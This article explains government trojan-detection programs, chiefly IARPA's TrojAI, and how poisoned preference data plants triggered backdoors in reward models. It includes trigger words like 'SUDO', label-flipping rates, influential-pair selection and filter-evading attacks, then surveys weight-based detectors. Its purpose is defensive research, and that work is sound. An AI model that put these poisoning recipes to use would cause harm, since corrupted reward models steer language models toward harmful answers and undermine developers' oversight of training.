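# What government trojan detection programs teach about finding planted behaviors in reward models

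## Reward models, trojans and how the detectors were tested

A reward model, which some authors call a preference model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. A language model writes too many answers during training for people to grade, so developers train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer and use its scores instead. Anyone who corrupts the reward model can steer what the language model learns. The corruption may not show in everyday use if it takes effect only when a particular word, phrase or topic appears.

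Researchers have looked for this kind of hidden behavior in other kinds of network since the late 2010s. One of the fullest records of how well these searches work comes from TrojAI, a program of blind tests that began in 2020 under the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence community. TrojAI had no round on reward models, so its results apply to them only by inference. How strong that inference is depends on what a reward model does and what the tests measured.

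### How a reward model learns, and what its score does

Training starts from preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair with a label for the answer that people preferred. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. Nobody supplies correct scores. Training only pushes the preferred answer above the rejected one, and the usual loss (the quantity that training drives down) for a single pair is

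loss = −log sigmoid( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The sigmoid of the gap serves as an estimate of the probability that a person would choose the first answer over the second.

Suppose the prompt asks how to get coffee out of a shirt, people preferred answer A to answer B, and the reward model currently gives A 1.5 and B 0.5. The gap is 1, its sigmoid is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the label were reversed, the gap would be −1 and the loss 1.31, and training would push the two scores toward the opposite order nearly three times as hard. The loss depends only on the gap, so adding 100 to both scores doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

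Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the scores to train the language model. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and they choose its strength, β. If the training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score. If A and B are the only possible answers, both equally likely at first, and A scores 1 point higher, the language model ends up giving A 73% of the time with β = 1 and 98% of the time with a weaker penalty of β = 0.25.

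If the reward model adds 3 points to answer B whenever the prompt contains the word "linen", B scores 3.5 against A's 1.5. With β = 1, the language model then learns to give the worse answer 88% of the time on prompts with that word and 27% of the time on other prompts. Someone who checks the reward model on ordinary prompts will see nothing wrong. An attacker might plant such a bonus by, for example, adding false labels to the preference data.

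### Trojans, triggers and attack success

The "linen" bonus is a trojan, a hidden, planted behavior that a model shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, a phrase, an image patch, a style or a concept. Many authors call a trojan a "backdoor". Models are called poisoned if they contain a trojan and clean otherwise.

The standard example of a trojan involves traffic signs. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who adds a few training pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labeled "speed limit sign". The trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but misclassifies those with a yellow square. Strictly, the trigger in such a case is the combination of the patch and the object it is on. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, said in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program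 Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that a sticky note might cause a stop sign to be classified as a yield sign, while the same note on a yield sign would probably do nothing. TrojAI's testers built many of their image models this way. During training, they also put the patch on other kinds of object without changing the label, so that the network had to learn the patch and the object together.

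*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a text example. The testers trained a language model to answer questions properly but, when the prompt contained a trigger phrase, to slide from the correct answer into an advertisement for a fictional product. The poisoned model also wrote new advertisements, suited to the question, that were not in its training data. An earlier, cruder design had a flaw that matters for interpreting the scores. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer", and a poisoned model given only "mercury" would supply the other two words, because it had met the sequence so often during the training that planted the trojan. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that this made trojans easier to find, particularly in the language-model round of April 2024.

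The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the planted behavior appears. If a classifier misreads 93 of 100 stop signs with yellow squares, the rate is 93%. Reese put it at 90–95% for some of TrojAI's test models, and the testers set high minimum rates. In the April 2024 round, for example, every trigger in a poisoned model had to work more than 95% of the time. The results therefore mostly cover trojans that almost always work, although an attacker with many chances to use a trigger could accept one that works much less often. For a reward model, a reasonable equivalent would be the share of triggered pairs in which the worse answer gets the higher score.

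Detectors can mistake two other things for trojans. The first is ordinary error, since a badly trained network may misread a whole category of input with no attacker involved. The second is the adversarial example, an input that someone optimizes after training to fool a network that nobody poisoned. A pattern that sets off unwanted behavior although nobody planted it is called a natural trigger (Reese and colleagues say "natural trojan"). The testers tried to keep their models accurate and hard to fool so that trojans would be easier to distinguish, but false alarms remained a problem until the program ended.

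### How TrojAI ran its tests

According to its *TrojAI* web page, IARPA presented the program to prospective bidders on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. The agency had originally planned a two-year effort, according to its *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*. In 2022 it added a second phase, which covered more kinds of task and introduced the aim of removing trojans as well as detecting them. Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the four contracted teams, which finished in December 2024. The final report is dated 23 January 2026.

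TrojAI assumed that someone receives a finished network from a supplier or a model-sharing site, cannot see how its makers trained it, and wants to know whether to trust it. That fits a developer who downloads a reward model. It fits less well when a developer trained the reward model in-house and still has the preference data, because that developer can search the data too, and TrojAI almost entirely left out data-cleaning defenses.

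The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, ran the tests. Each team submitted its detector as a software container. NIST ran the container on its own machines, without internet access, against models the team had never seen, and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. This was more complicated than sending the test models to the teams, but it kept people from studying the models by hand, since the purpose was to measure automatic tools.

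Each test, or round, had its own task, leaderboard and set of models. For a typical round, NIST divided the models into three sets. It published the training set, with the answers, so that teams could build their detectors. It kept the test set secret and scored submissions on it, as often as every 12 hours. With that many attempts, a team can raise its score by trial and error without its detector getting any better on new models. NIST therefore kept a second secret set, the holdout set, to check how much this had happened.

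Over the whole program the testers built 19,264 models for these sets, about half of them with trojans. A selection of rounds from the final report shows how the tasks and the numbers changed:

| Round | Task | Training | Test | Holdout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| March 2021 | Judging whether a text is positive or negative | 1,656 | 504 | 504 |
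| September 2021 | Answering questions from a passage | 120 | 360 | 360 |
| December 2022 | Spotting malware in PDF files | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| July 2023 | Steering an agent through a grid | 238 | 238 | 238 |
| April 2024 | Language models, pretraining round | 12 | 12 | none |
| October 2024 | Language models, instruction round | 11 | 136 | none |

The number of training models fell partly because NIST wanted to encourage more general detection methods. A team with a thousand models labeled clean or poisoned can train a classifier to recognize whatever distinguishes the two groups in that round, but the classifier may be useless elsewhere. In some rounds, NIST released just one clean and one poisoned model. Anyone inspecting a suspect reward model would probably have similarly few examples, since there is unlikely to be a public collection of a thousand comparable reward models, half of them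 poisoned.

The rounds on reinforcement learning come closest to the problem of a corrupted reward. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and training strengthens the actions that earn reward. TrojAI's testers trained agents to cross a small grid to a green goal square without stepping into lava. To plant a trojan, they altered the reward so that when the trigger was in view, the agent earned it for entering lava instead of for reaching the goal. Reese and colleagues call this altered reward the most important difference between the clean and the poisoned set-up, because it determines what the agent learns. A poisoned reward model would corrupt a language model in the same way. But the detectors in these rounds examined the trained agents, not the reward, which was a formula the testers had written.

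### Scoring a detector

For each model, a detector estimated the probability that the model contained a trojan. TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability a detector gave to the correct answer, averaged over all models. Lower is better. The other main measure, ROC-AUC, considers every pair of one poisoned and one clean model. It is the share of pairs in which the detector gave the poisoned model the higher probability, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

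Here are two imaginary detectors on the same five models.

| Model | Truth | Cautious detector | Its loss | Confident detector | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | poisoned | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.999 | 0.00 |
| 2 | poisoned | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | poisoned | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 4 | clean | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | clean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.00 |
| Average | | | 0.43 | | 0.93 |

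Three poisoned and two clean models make six pairs. Both detectors rank five of them correctly and misrank only model 3 against model 4, so both have a ROC-AUC of 5/6, or 0.83. They also classify every model the same way at a cut-off of 0.5. But the confident detector has more than twice the loss of the other, and does worse than a detector that always outputs 0.5, which would have a loss of 0.69. Nearly all of its loss comes from a single confident mistake. Limiting its outputs to between 0.05 and 0.95 reduces the loss to 0.64 without making it any better at distinguishing poisoned models from clean ones.

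Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's early detectors often classified models correctly but gave badly calibrated probabilities, and that teams spent significant time adjusting and clipping them. To pass the first round, a detector needed a cross-entropy loss below 0.3465, half the loss of a detector that always answers 0.5. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) lists holdout scores for submissions that had already passed on the test set. The best had a loss of 0.22 and a ROC-AUC of 0.97. Two others missed the threshold on the holdout set, with losses of 0.40 and 0.41, although each still ranked the poisoned model above the clean one in about 89% of pairs. With 100 holdout models, NIST's margin of error for those losses was about 0.12, more than either team missed by.

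The program eventually made ROC-AUC its primary measure, so that scores would reflect how well a detector separated poisoned models from clean ones rather than how well its makers had tuned the probabilities. (The final report's closing chapter describes the change more loosely, as a shift of focus to both measures.) This was sensible for comparing methods, but ROC-AUC describes how a detector ranks many models. A developer with one suspect reward model needs a cut-off for judging that model, and a high ROC-AUC doesn't show where to set it.

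Some of the later scores also come from only a few models. If half of the twelve test models of April 2024 were clean and half were poisoned, ROC-AUC was computed from 36 pairs of one clean and one poisoned model, and ranking a single pair the other way would change it by almost 0.03. NIST's guide to the leaderboard, *Results*, warns that cross-entropy scores apply only to the set of models used to compute them and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

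### Training from scratch or from a shared model

The way the testers made their models affected the difficulty of a round as much as the task did. A network trained from scratch starts with random weights, the numerical parameters that determine its behavior. Two such networks can learn the same task equally well and end up with quite different weights. Fine-tuning continues training an already trained network on new data, which usually changes the weights only a little.

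If an inspector has a reference model, meaning a known clean model from which the suspect was fine-tuned, they can subtract one from the other and study only the change. Suppose a weight is 0.50 in a public reference model and between 0.49 and 0.51 in ten clean fine-tuned copies. An eleventh copy with a value of 0.56 deserves a closer look. Across eleven networks trained from scratch, the same weight might fall anywhere from −1 to 1, so 0.56 would not stand out. Real detectors combine many weights at once, but they benefit from a reference model in the same way.

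Reese and colleagues say that starting from public pretrained models made detection significantly easier for methods that analyze weights. Partly for that reason, they trained models from scratch wherever they could, but they could not afford to do so for large models. The object-detection rounds were among the first to start from public pretrained models, and every language-model round did so. Trigger inversion, which uses optimization to search for an input change that sets off a planted behavior, worked better on models trained from scratch. A weight-based detector's high score on language models therefore can't be compared directly with its lower score on an early image round.

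Reward models look easier to inspect in this respect, because a reference model often exists. Developers commonly make a reward model by taking an existing language model, replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and fine-tuning it on preference data. The inspector still has to obtain the original model and have reason to believe it is clean. The change in the weights will also contain everything the reward model learned about human preferences, along with any trojan.

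### What the program left out

The program covered some areas only partly or not at all. Reese and colleagues name AI agents, models built for advanced reasoning, speech and other sound, and the larger frontier models, such as those above seven billion parameters. The seven billion figure is approximate, since the largest test models described in their methods chapter had nine billion. They also write that they had "limited opportunities" to study weaknesses introduced during fine-tuning stages such as instruction tuning and RLHF. Their literature review describes an attack through poisoned human feedback, but none of the 27 model collections in the final report consists of reward models.

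Some triggers in the image rounds changed the whole picture, for example by giving it a sepia tint. The triggers in the text rounds were only words or short phrases inserted somewhere in the input, so those rounds offer little evidence about trojans that respond to the tone or style of an entire prompt.

It is unclear whether anyone is filling these gaps. The final report mentions unnamed programs at IARPA and at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that are "looking to pick up where we are leaving off". ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that in April 2025 IARPA's then director spoke of a next round of research on language models, covering skewed training data, hallucinations and leaks of classified material. The five AI programs that IARPA (2026) released in April 2026 cover topics such as satellite imagery, circuit design and online video, and the agency describes none of them as a search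 for trojans. The closest successor appears to be a joint program of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, which DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced in June. It will fund university research on interpretability, control of AI systems and robustness against deliberate attack, but the announcement does not mention trojans. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) urge the government to recruit a program manager, at one of these agencies or a similar one, for a new effort to detect models that an attacker has subverted.

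## How preference data can plant a trojan in a reward model

TrojAI included little work on RLHF, but other researchers have planted trojans in reward models, usually by corrupting a small share of the preference data, and measured how well the trojans work. A corrupted reward model doesn't always corrupt the language model trained on its scores, so the two models need separate tests.

### Who could poison a reward model

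An annotator, a supplier of preference data or a publisher of reward models could plant a trojan, and each controls something different.

An annotator has the least control over the data. In Anthropic's public preference data, the same person wrote each prompt and marked the better of two answers from a language model. A malicious annotator in this setup can put a trigger in the prompt and mark the wrong answer, but cannot write the answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) suggests making this harder by having one person write the prompt and another rank the answers. Chatbot users have similar power if the developer trains on their ratings. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) tested this with 2,000 pairs, 10% of them poisoned, and the planted content appeared in about 5% of the model's open-ended answers.

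A supplier of preference data can change the prompts, answers and labels. Collecting preferences is expensive, so many developers use public datasets. One popular dataset takes its labels from votes on Reddit. A company that runs RLHF for customers can also change their data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a platform that finds the pairs about a chosen topic in a customer's data and reverses their labels.

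A publisher of downloadable reward models controls the weights, and nobody else sees the training data. The publisher therefore has no reason to keep the poisoned share of the data small, and can test the model against known detectors before releasing it. Model-sharing sites offer little protection. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out that safer file formats prevent a model file from running malicious code but don't prevent malicious behavior in the model itself, and that platforms share no standard integrity check. A developer who downloads such a model has the weights but not the training data, as TrojAI assumed.

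### How false labels reverse a ranking

Suppose a user asks how to break into a neighbor's house. Answer A is a refusal, and answer B gives instructions. Honest annotators prefer A. An attacker takes a few pairs like this one, adds the word "SUDO" to the end of each prompt, and labels the harmful answer as preferred.

A reward model that ignored the extra word would keep getting the poisoned pairs wrong. If it scored A 3 points above B every time, its loss would be 0.05 on an honest pair and 3.05 on a poisoned one, and each poisoned pair would push on the scores about 20 times as hard as an honest one. No single gap between A and B fits both groups of pairs. Training can reduce the loss on both only by making the gap depend on the word that separates them. The scores might end up like this:

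| Prompt | A (refuses) | B (explains) | Gap | Estimated chance that people prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without "SUDO" | 2.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 | 95% |
| With "SUDO" | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 12% |

If the poisoned pairs cover many subjects, the reward model links the reversed preference to the trigger rather than to one subject, such as burglary. Its scores on prompts without the trigger don't change.

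### Rando and Tramèr's experiments

Rando and Tramèr carried out this attack on the part of Anthropic's data in which annotators chose the less harmful answer, about 42,500 pairs. They picked pairs at random, added "SUDO" to the prompts and swapped the labels. They altered 212 pairs at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 4,253 at 10%. They built reward models from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Meta's family of open-weight language models. They then measured accuracy, the percentage of pairs in which the answer people preferred gets the higher score. They did this on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger.

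| Poisoned share | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

Averaged over the two model sizes, poisoning 0.5% of the data cut accuracy from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. That is closer to chance (50%) than to a full reversal of the model's rankings. If the trigger reversed every ranking, a model that agrees with the labels 74% of the time would score 26%. The 7B model came near that only when the attackers poisoned 5% or more of the data.

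The 7B model with 0.5% poisoning scored the worse answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs, far below the success rates that TrojAI's testers required. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since even a clean reward model disagrees with the labels on a quarter of the pairs. Still, a detector developed on triggers that almost always work could easily miss a trojan this weak.

The attack worked about as well with six other triggers, including a single dollar sign and strings of nonsense, as it did with "SUDO". Poisoning the pairs with the greatest difference in harm worked better than choosing pairs at random when the poisoning rate was 3%, bringing the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger present down to 29%, but it worked worse at 0.5%. Higher poisoning rates also made the wrong rankings more confident, especially on pairs that the model had ranked most confidently without the trigger.

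Rando and Tramèr then used the poisoned 7B reward models to train language models of both sizes with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A clean reward model graded the language models' answers to 224 test prompts, with and without "SUDO". The planted behavior emerged only when 5% of the pairs, about 2,100, were poisoned, and it became stronger at 10%. At those rates, the trigger brought out harmful answers even on topics that were not in the training data, while answers to ordinary prompts stayed as safe as before. Two variants worked at 3%. Running PPO over the data twice gave a weaker effect, and poisoning only prompts about murder worked well on that topic but poorly on others.

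The attack assumes that nobody checks the labels and that the developer uses the same prompts to train both models. Even under these assumptions, the paper says that poisoning 5% of the preference data might be impractical for a real attacker.

### Why the language model is harder to poison

The harmful answers that the attacker falsely labels are already in the data when a reward model trains, but during reinforcement learning the language model must write a harmful answer before the reward model can reward it. The trigger must also appear in the prompts. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, only about 212 of the 42,500 prompts contain it. If the developer switches to new prompts, probably none do, and the reward model's trojan then has no effect on the training. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model also hinders the attack.

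*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) measured how much the attack's success depends on what the language model already writes. The attacker in the paper wants the model to mention a particular company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, in a positive or negative tone. The experiments used a simpler form of training than PPO, in which the language model writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the language model trains on the picks. The attack succeeded in every case where the language model made the desired mention in more than 5.3% of its answers at the start. This may be because the reward model can only pick an answer with the mention if at least one of the 32 contains it. That happens in 82% of batches if every answer has a 5.3% chance of containing the mention, but in only 3% if the chance is 0.1%.

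The attackers in this study also poisoned the examples on which the language model first trained, which gave them an advantage. With both kinds of data poisoned, the attack succeeded for 18 of 24 combinations of subject, tone and dataset. In ten of them, the language model ended up making the desired mention in response to at least 95% of prompts. When a clean reward model ranked the poisoned language model's answers instead, it rarely chose one with the mention until most of the answers contained it. Baumgärtner and colleagues therefore recommend taking the data for the two models from different sources.

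### What a poisoned reward model can still damage

Some uses of a reward model involve no reinforcement learning, so the attacker doesn't always need the trojan to carry over into a language model. For example, a developer can have a chatbot draft several answers and show the user the one that scores highest. Suppose a clean language model gives a harmful answer 2% of the time and drafts 16 answers. If a trigger in the prompt makes the reward model score harmful answers highest, the user sees a harmful answer about 28% of the time.

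Developers also use reward models to filter training examples. A poisoned reward model could keep bad examples and discard good ones, which would corrupt a model even if that model was never trained on the reward model's scores. Researchers also use reward models as graders, as Rando and Tramèr did, and as Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) did in *PoisonBench*, a test of how easily language models pick up poisoned preferences. If a grader had the same trojan as the model under test, it would give the harmful answers high scores. A poisoned reward model is therefore worth finding even if too little of its data was poisoned to affect PPO.

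### Kinds of trigger

A fixed string such as "SUDO" is the easiest trigger to plant and the closest to the ones in TrojAI's text rounds. Fu and colleagues poisoned language models to mention Tesla in response to a trigger, and compared several strings. In Llama 3 8B, "SUDO" raised the rate of mentions by 97 percentage points, while "What do you think?" raised it by 6 and "please" by 7. Everyday phrases would be more useful to an attacker who wants ordinary users to set off the trojan, but they are harder to plant, probably because many unpoisoned preference pairs contain similar wording.

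A topic or named entity can be a trigger, as when a dishonest RLHF platform reverses the labels on one subject. Such a trigger needs no added text, so an inspector has no odd string to find. A trigger can also be more general than the examples that planted it. Fu and colleagues poisoned pairs whose prompts gave the current year as 2024 or 2025 and left those for 2022 and 2023 clean. Llama 3 8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for each year from 2020 to 2023 and between 27 and 32 for each year from 2024 to 2027, although the training data never mentioned 2026 or 2027.

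Style is even harder to pin down. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used anger combined with a violent request as the trigger. They poisoned 1% of the preference data with 100 varied angry phrases and trained Llama 3.2 3B with PPO. The model then gave harmful answers to 66% of violent requests that came with angry phrases it had not seen. A model poisoned with "SUDO" instead gave harmful answers to 44%, which means much of the harm did not come from the planted style.

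The trigger can also be in the answer. The attack in *RLHFPoison* (2023) reverses selected labels so that the reward model favors longer answers, and Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack makes it favor answers that mention an entity the attacker chose. In 88% of comparisons on Anthropic's data, their poisoned reward models ranked such an answer above the one people had preferred. A clean reward model did so in 22%, and the poisoned models were no less accurate on ordinary pairs. Nobody has to type this kind of trigger, because the language model gets a higher score whenever it writes the trigger itself. The mentions can then spread to answers where they don't belong, which makes the effect easier to notice. An attack is still harder to prove, because reward models learn similar biases, including one toward length, without any attacker.

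### What has changed since 2023

Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. In place of a reward model's score, DPO uses β times the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the language model gives an answer to the probability that the starting model gives it. The attacker's chosen answers are in the training data, so the language model doesn't have to generate them itself.

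Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) report in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* that DPO can be poisoned with 0.5% of the data, but only if the attacker first trains a clean model on the data and uses it to select the most influential pairs. With 0.5% of pairs poisoned this way, Llama 2 7B scored 3.42 on a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5 when the trigger was present, about the same as with 4% of pairs poisoned at random. The pairs selected for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those selected for two other models. The attack therefore suits a supplier who has the whole dataset and knows which model the developer will train, and is far less practical for a single annotator.

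Even with DPO, a model's rankings are easier to corrupt than its writing. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) poisoned 10% of the preference pairs and found that the models learned the false preference, but that it carried over only partly to their written answers.

An attack through PPO may not require poisoning 5% of the data. When Dutta and colleagues poisoned 1%, their Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 62% of violent requests containing "SUDO". However, they poisoned only violent requests, which resembles the murder attack that worked for Rando and Tramèr at 3%, and their models often gave harmful answers without the trigger. The 5% figure is best read as the result of one set-up, not as a safety threshold. Size does not reliably protect a model either. Fu and colleagues tested 22 language models with 3% of the pairs poisoned, and the average rise in planted mentions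 ranged from under 1 to 82 percentage points. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

Newer attacks also make the data harder to check. *DPOison-VL* (2026) poisons models that take both images and text by imperceptibly changing the images, while leaving every preference label correct. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) corrupts reward models for image generators with pairs that look clean and pass the usual quality filters. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried several filters on text data. The best one caught about 60% of the specially selected poisoned pairs but missed most of those poisoned at random. Developers who have the preference data can't rely on finding the poison there, so they have reason to inspect the reward model too.

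A language model can contain a trojan even if its reward model doesn't. Developers increasingly train language models with rewards from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. This method uses no reward model, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker can still plant a trojan through the training data. According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning can also strengthen a trojan already in the model.

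Researchers who want to test detectors on poisoned reward models still rely on old examples. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr released a set of poisoned reward models and language models trained on their scores, and entrants in a 2024 competition searched for triggers in language models poisoned through RLHF. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) warns that poisoned reward models could spread through public repositories, and its example is a 7B model from the 2023 release with 10% of its data poisoned. That model scores 41.8% on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, while a recent public model of similar size scores 87.0%. Few developers would now choose the older model, and an attacker who wanted downloads would start from a much better one. Finding the trojan in the 2023 model is therefore weak evidence that a detector would find one in a reward model that people use.

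## The case for inspecting the weights

Training on poisoned data changes a model's behavior by changing its weights. The case for inspecting the weights is that these changes form a pattern that a statistical test can detect, even if the inspector doesn't know the trigger. The inspector doesn't have to run the suspect model, collect test inputs or guess what the attacker wanted.

Such tests are also fast. Reese and colleagues report that the detector from TrojAI's team at the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) took about ten minutes to judge all the models in a malware round, whereas trigger inversion needs a new search for every model. Much the same code works on image classifiers, language models and game-playing agents, because the weights are numbers in each case. In several rounds, weight-based detectors ranked nearly every poisoned model above nearly every clean one. But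 their developers had no good theory of what a trojan looks like in the weights, and the most natural theory was wrong.

### Poisoned models do not simply have larger weights

The overall size of the weights did not distinguish poisoned image classifiers from clean ones in TrojAI's round 11, even though a poisoned model might be expected to have larger weights because it must react strongly to a small trigger. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared the two groups' average Frobenius norms, the usual measure of size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The groups overlapped so much that classifying models by norm had an accuracy of 0.5, no better than chance.

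The norms still held some information. When Huster and colleagues gave a standard machine-learning classifier the norm of each tensor (a block of weights, such as one layer's matrix), its accuracy on new models rose to 0.64. Poisoning had apparently changed the norms consistently, but not by making them all larger. Harmless differences in training, such as a higher learning rate, also change the norms and can easily hide a small effect.

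### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues then set theory aside and asked whether a simple weighted sum of a model's weights could separate clean models from poisoned ones. Their method needs a collection of models with the same architecture, each labeled clean or poisoned, and works as follows:

1. Flatten each model into one long list of weights, always in the same order. Leave out any tensor whose size varies between models, such as a last layer built for a different number of classes.
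2. Subtract the weights of the reference model, if there is one.
3. Divide each tensor by its standard deviation, so that a model doesn't stand out merely because it trained for longer.
4. Fit a small classifier to each tensor separately, test it on models held back from the fitting, and keep the 25 tensors that do best. Without this step, a table of 20 million weights could crowd out a more informative tensor of 64.
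5. Calculate how well each remaining weight ranks the models by itself, and keep the 1,000 weights whose ROC-AUC is furthest from 0.5 in either direction.
6. Fit a logistic regression, which multiplies each of the 1,000 values by a coefficient, adds them up and turns the sum into a probability with the sigmoid function.

Here is a toy version with four models and three weights, all in one tensor. The reference model's weights are 0.50, −0.20 and 0.80.

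| Model | Weights | Change, in hundredths | Change after normalizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean 1 | 0.52, −0.20, 0.78 | 2, 0, −2 | 1.22, 0.00, −1.22 |
| Clean 2 | 0.44, −0.17, 0.83 | −6, 3, 3 | −1.41, 0.71, 0.71 |
| Poisoned 1 | 0.49, −0.18, 0.79 | −1, 2, −1 | −0.71, 1.41, −0.71 |
| Poisoned 2 | 0.51, −0.16, 0.75 | 1, 4, −5 | 0.27, 1.07, −1.34 |

The largest overall change is in a clean model, so the size of the change would mislead an inspector. The middle weight is more useful. Before normalizing, it ranks three of the four clean–poisoned pairs correctly, missing one because Clean 2 changed more than Poisoned 1 in every weight. After normalizing, it ranks all four correctly, for a ROC-AUC of 1.0. The first weight scores 0.5, which is no better than chance. The third scores 0.25, which is as informative as 0.75 because the regression can give it a negative coefficient.

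If the method keeps only the middle weight, the regression's boundary will fall between 0.71 and 1.07. With a boundary of 0.89 and a coefficient of 10, the regression gives Clean 2 a 14% chance of being poisoned and Poisoned 2 an 86% chance. The procedure does not explain why poisoning would increase that weight.

The full method did well on five TrojAI rounds:

| Round | Task | Linear classifier, ROC-AUC | Best other entry |
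|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Detecting objects in images | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Classifying images | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 14 | Steering an agent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Answering questions | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Steering an agent, second version | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Most competing teams tailored their detectors to each round, while Huster and colleagues used the same settings throughout. When they did not subtract the reference model, the score fell to 0.90 on both round 10 and round 15. The classifier's probabilities were less reliable than its rankings. On round 16 its cross-entropy loss was 0.69, no better than always predicting a probability of 0.5. The method also failed on round 13, where the test models differed from the training models.

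### Why it needs so many labeled models

The classifier generally needs about 50 labeled models to work well, because with too few, many irrelevant weights separate the clean models from the poisoned ones by luck. As a rough calculation, suppose an inspector has ten clean and ten poisoned models, each with 100 million weights, none of them related to poisoning. The chance that a given weight is higher in every poisoned model than in any clean one, or lower in every one, is 2 in 184,756. About 1,080 of the 100 million weights would pass that test, enough to fill all 1,000 places. With 25 models of each kind, the expected number is practically zero.

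Round 9, for example, had nine combinations of language task and architecture, which left only about 23 training models for each classifier, and many classifiers did poorly. Huster and colleagues then added the round's test models, which TrojAI had published, to the training data. With about four times as many models, every classifier reached at least 0.6 on the holdout set, but the average was still only 0.77, so a shortage of examples was only part of the difficulty.

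For a reward model, an inspector could create the labeled models by training dozens of clean and poisoned versions from the same starting model. The inspector would have to choose which trojans to plant, and the classifier might learn to recognize only those.

### Networks that started from random weights

Hidden units in a network have no natural order. If two units in a layer swap places and take their connections with them, the network computes the same function, but its list of weights changes. Networks fine-tuned from a shared model usually keep that model's order. In networks trained from different random starting weights, position 5,000 in one list has no relation to position 5,000 in another, so comparing the weights at that position is meaningless.

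Huster and colleagues dealt with this by sorting the values in each tensor from smallest to largest. The lists (0.1, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.4, 0.1) both become (0.1, 0.4, 0.9). Sorting keeps every value but loses its position, so the classifier in effect uses the distribution of the weights, for example whether the thousandth-largest weight in a layer is unusually large.

They tried this on networks from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which started from random weights, and on networks from TrojAI's round 11, which started from public pretrained models.

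| Source | Network and dataset | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 challenge | Small convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 2022 challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | ResNet, CIFAR-100 photographs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2022 challenge | Vision transformer, German traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11 | MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11 | ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
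| Round 11 | Vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the method work on two kinds of network where it had been close to guessing, but it discarded useful information about the fine-tuned models. How much this hurts performance is less certain than it appears from the table, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on round 11's official leaderboard. Sorting also isn't always necessary for models trained from random weights. It hardly affected the scores for the agents in rounds 14 and 16, which were trained this way.

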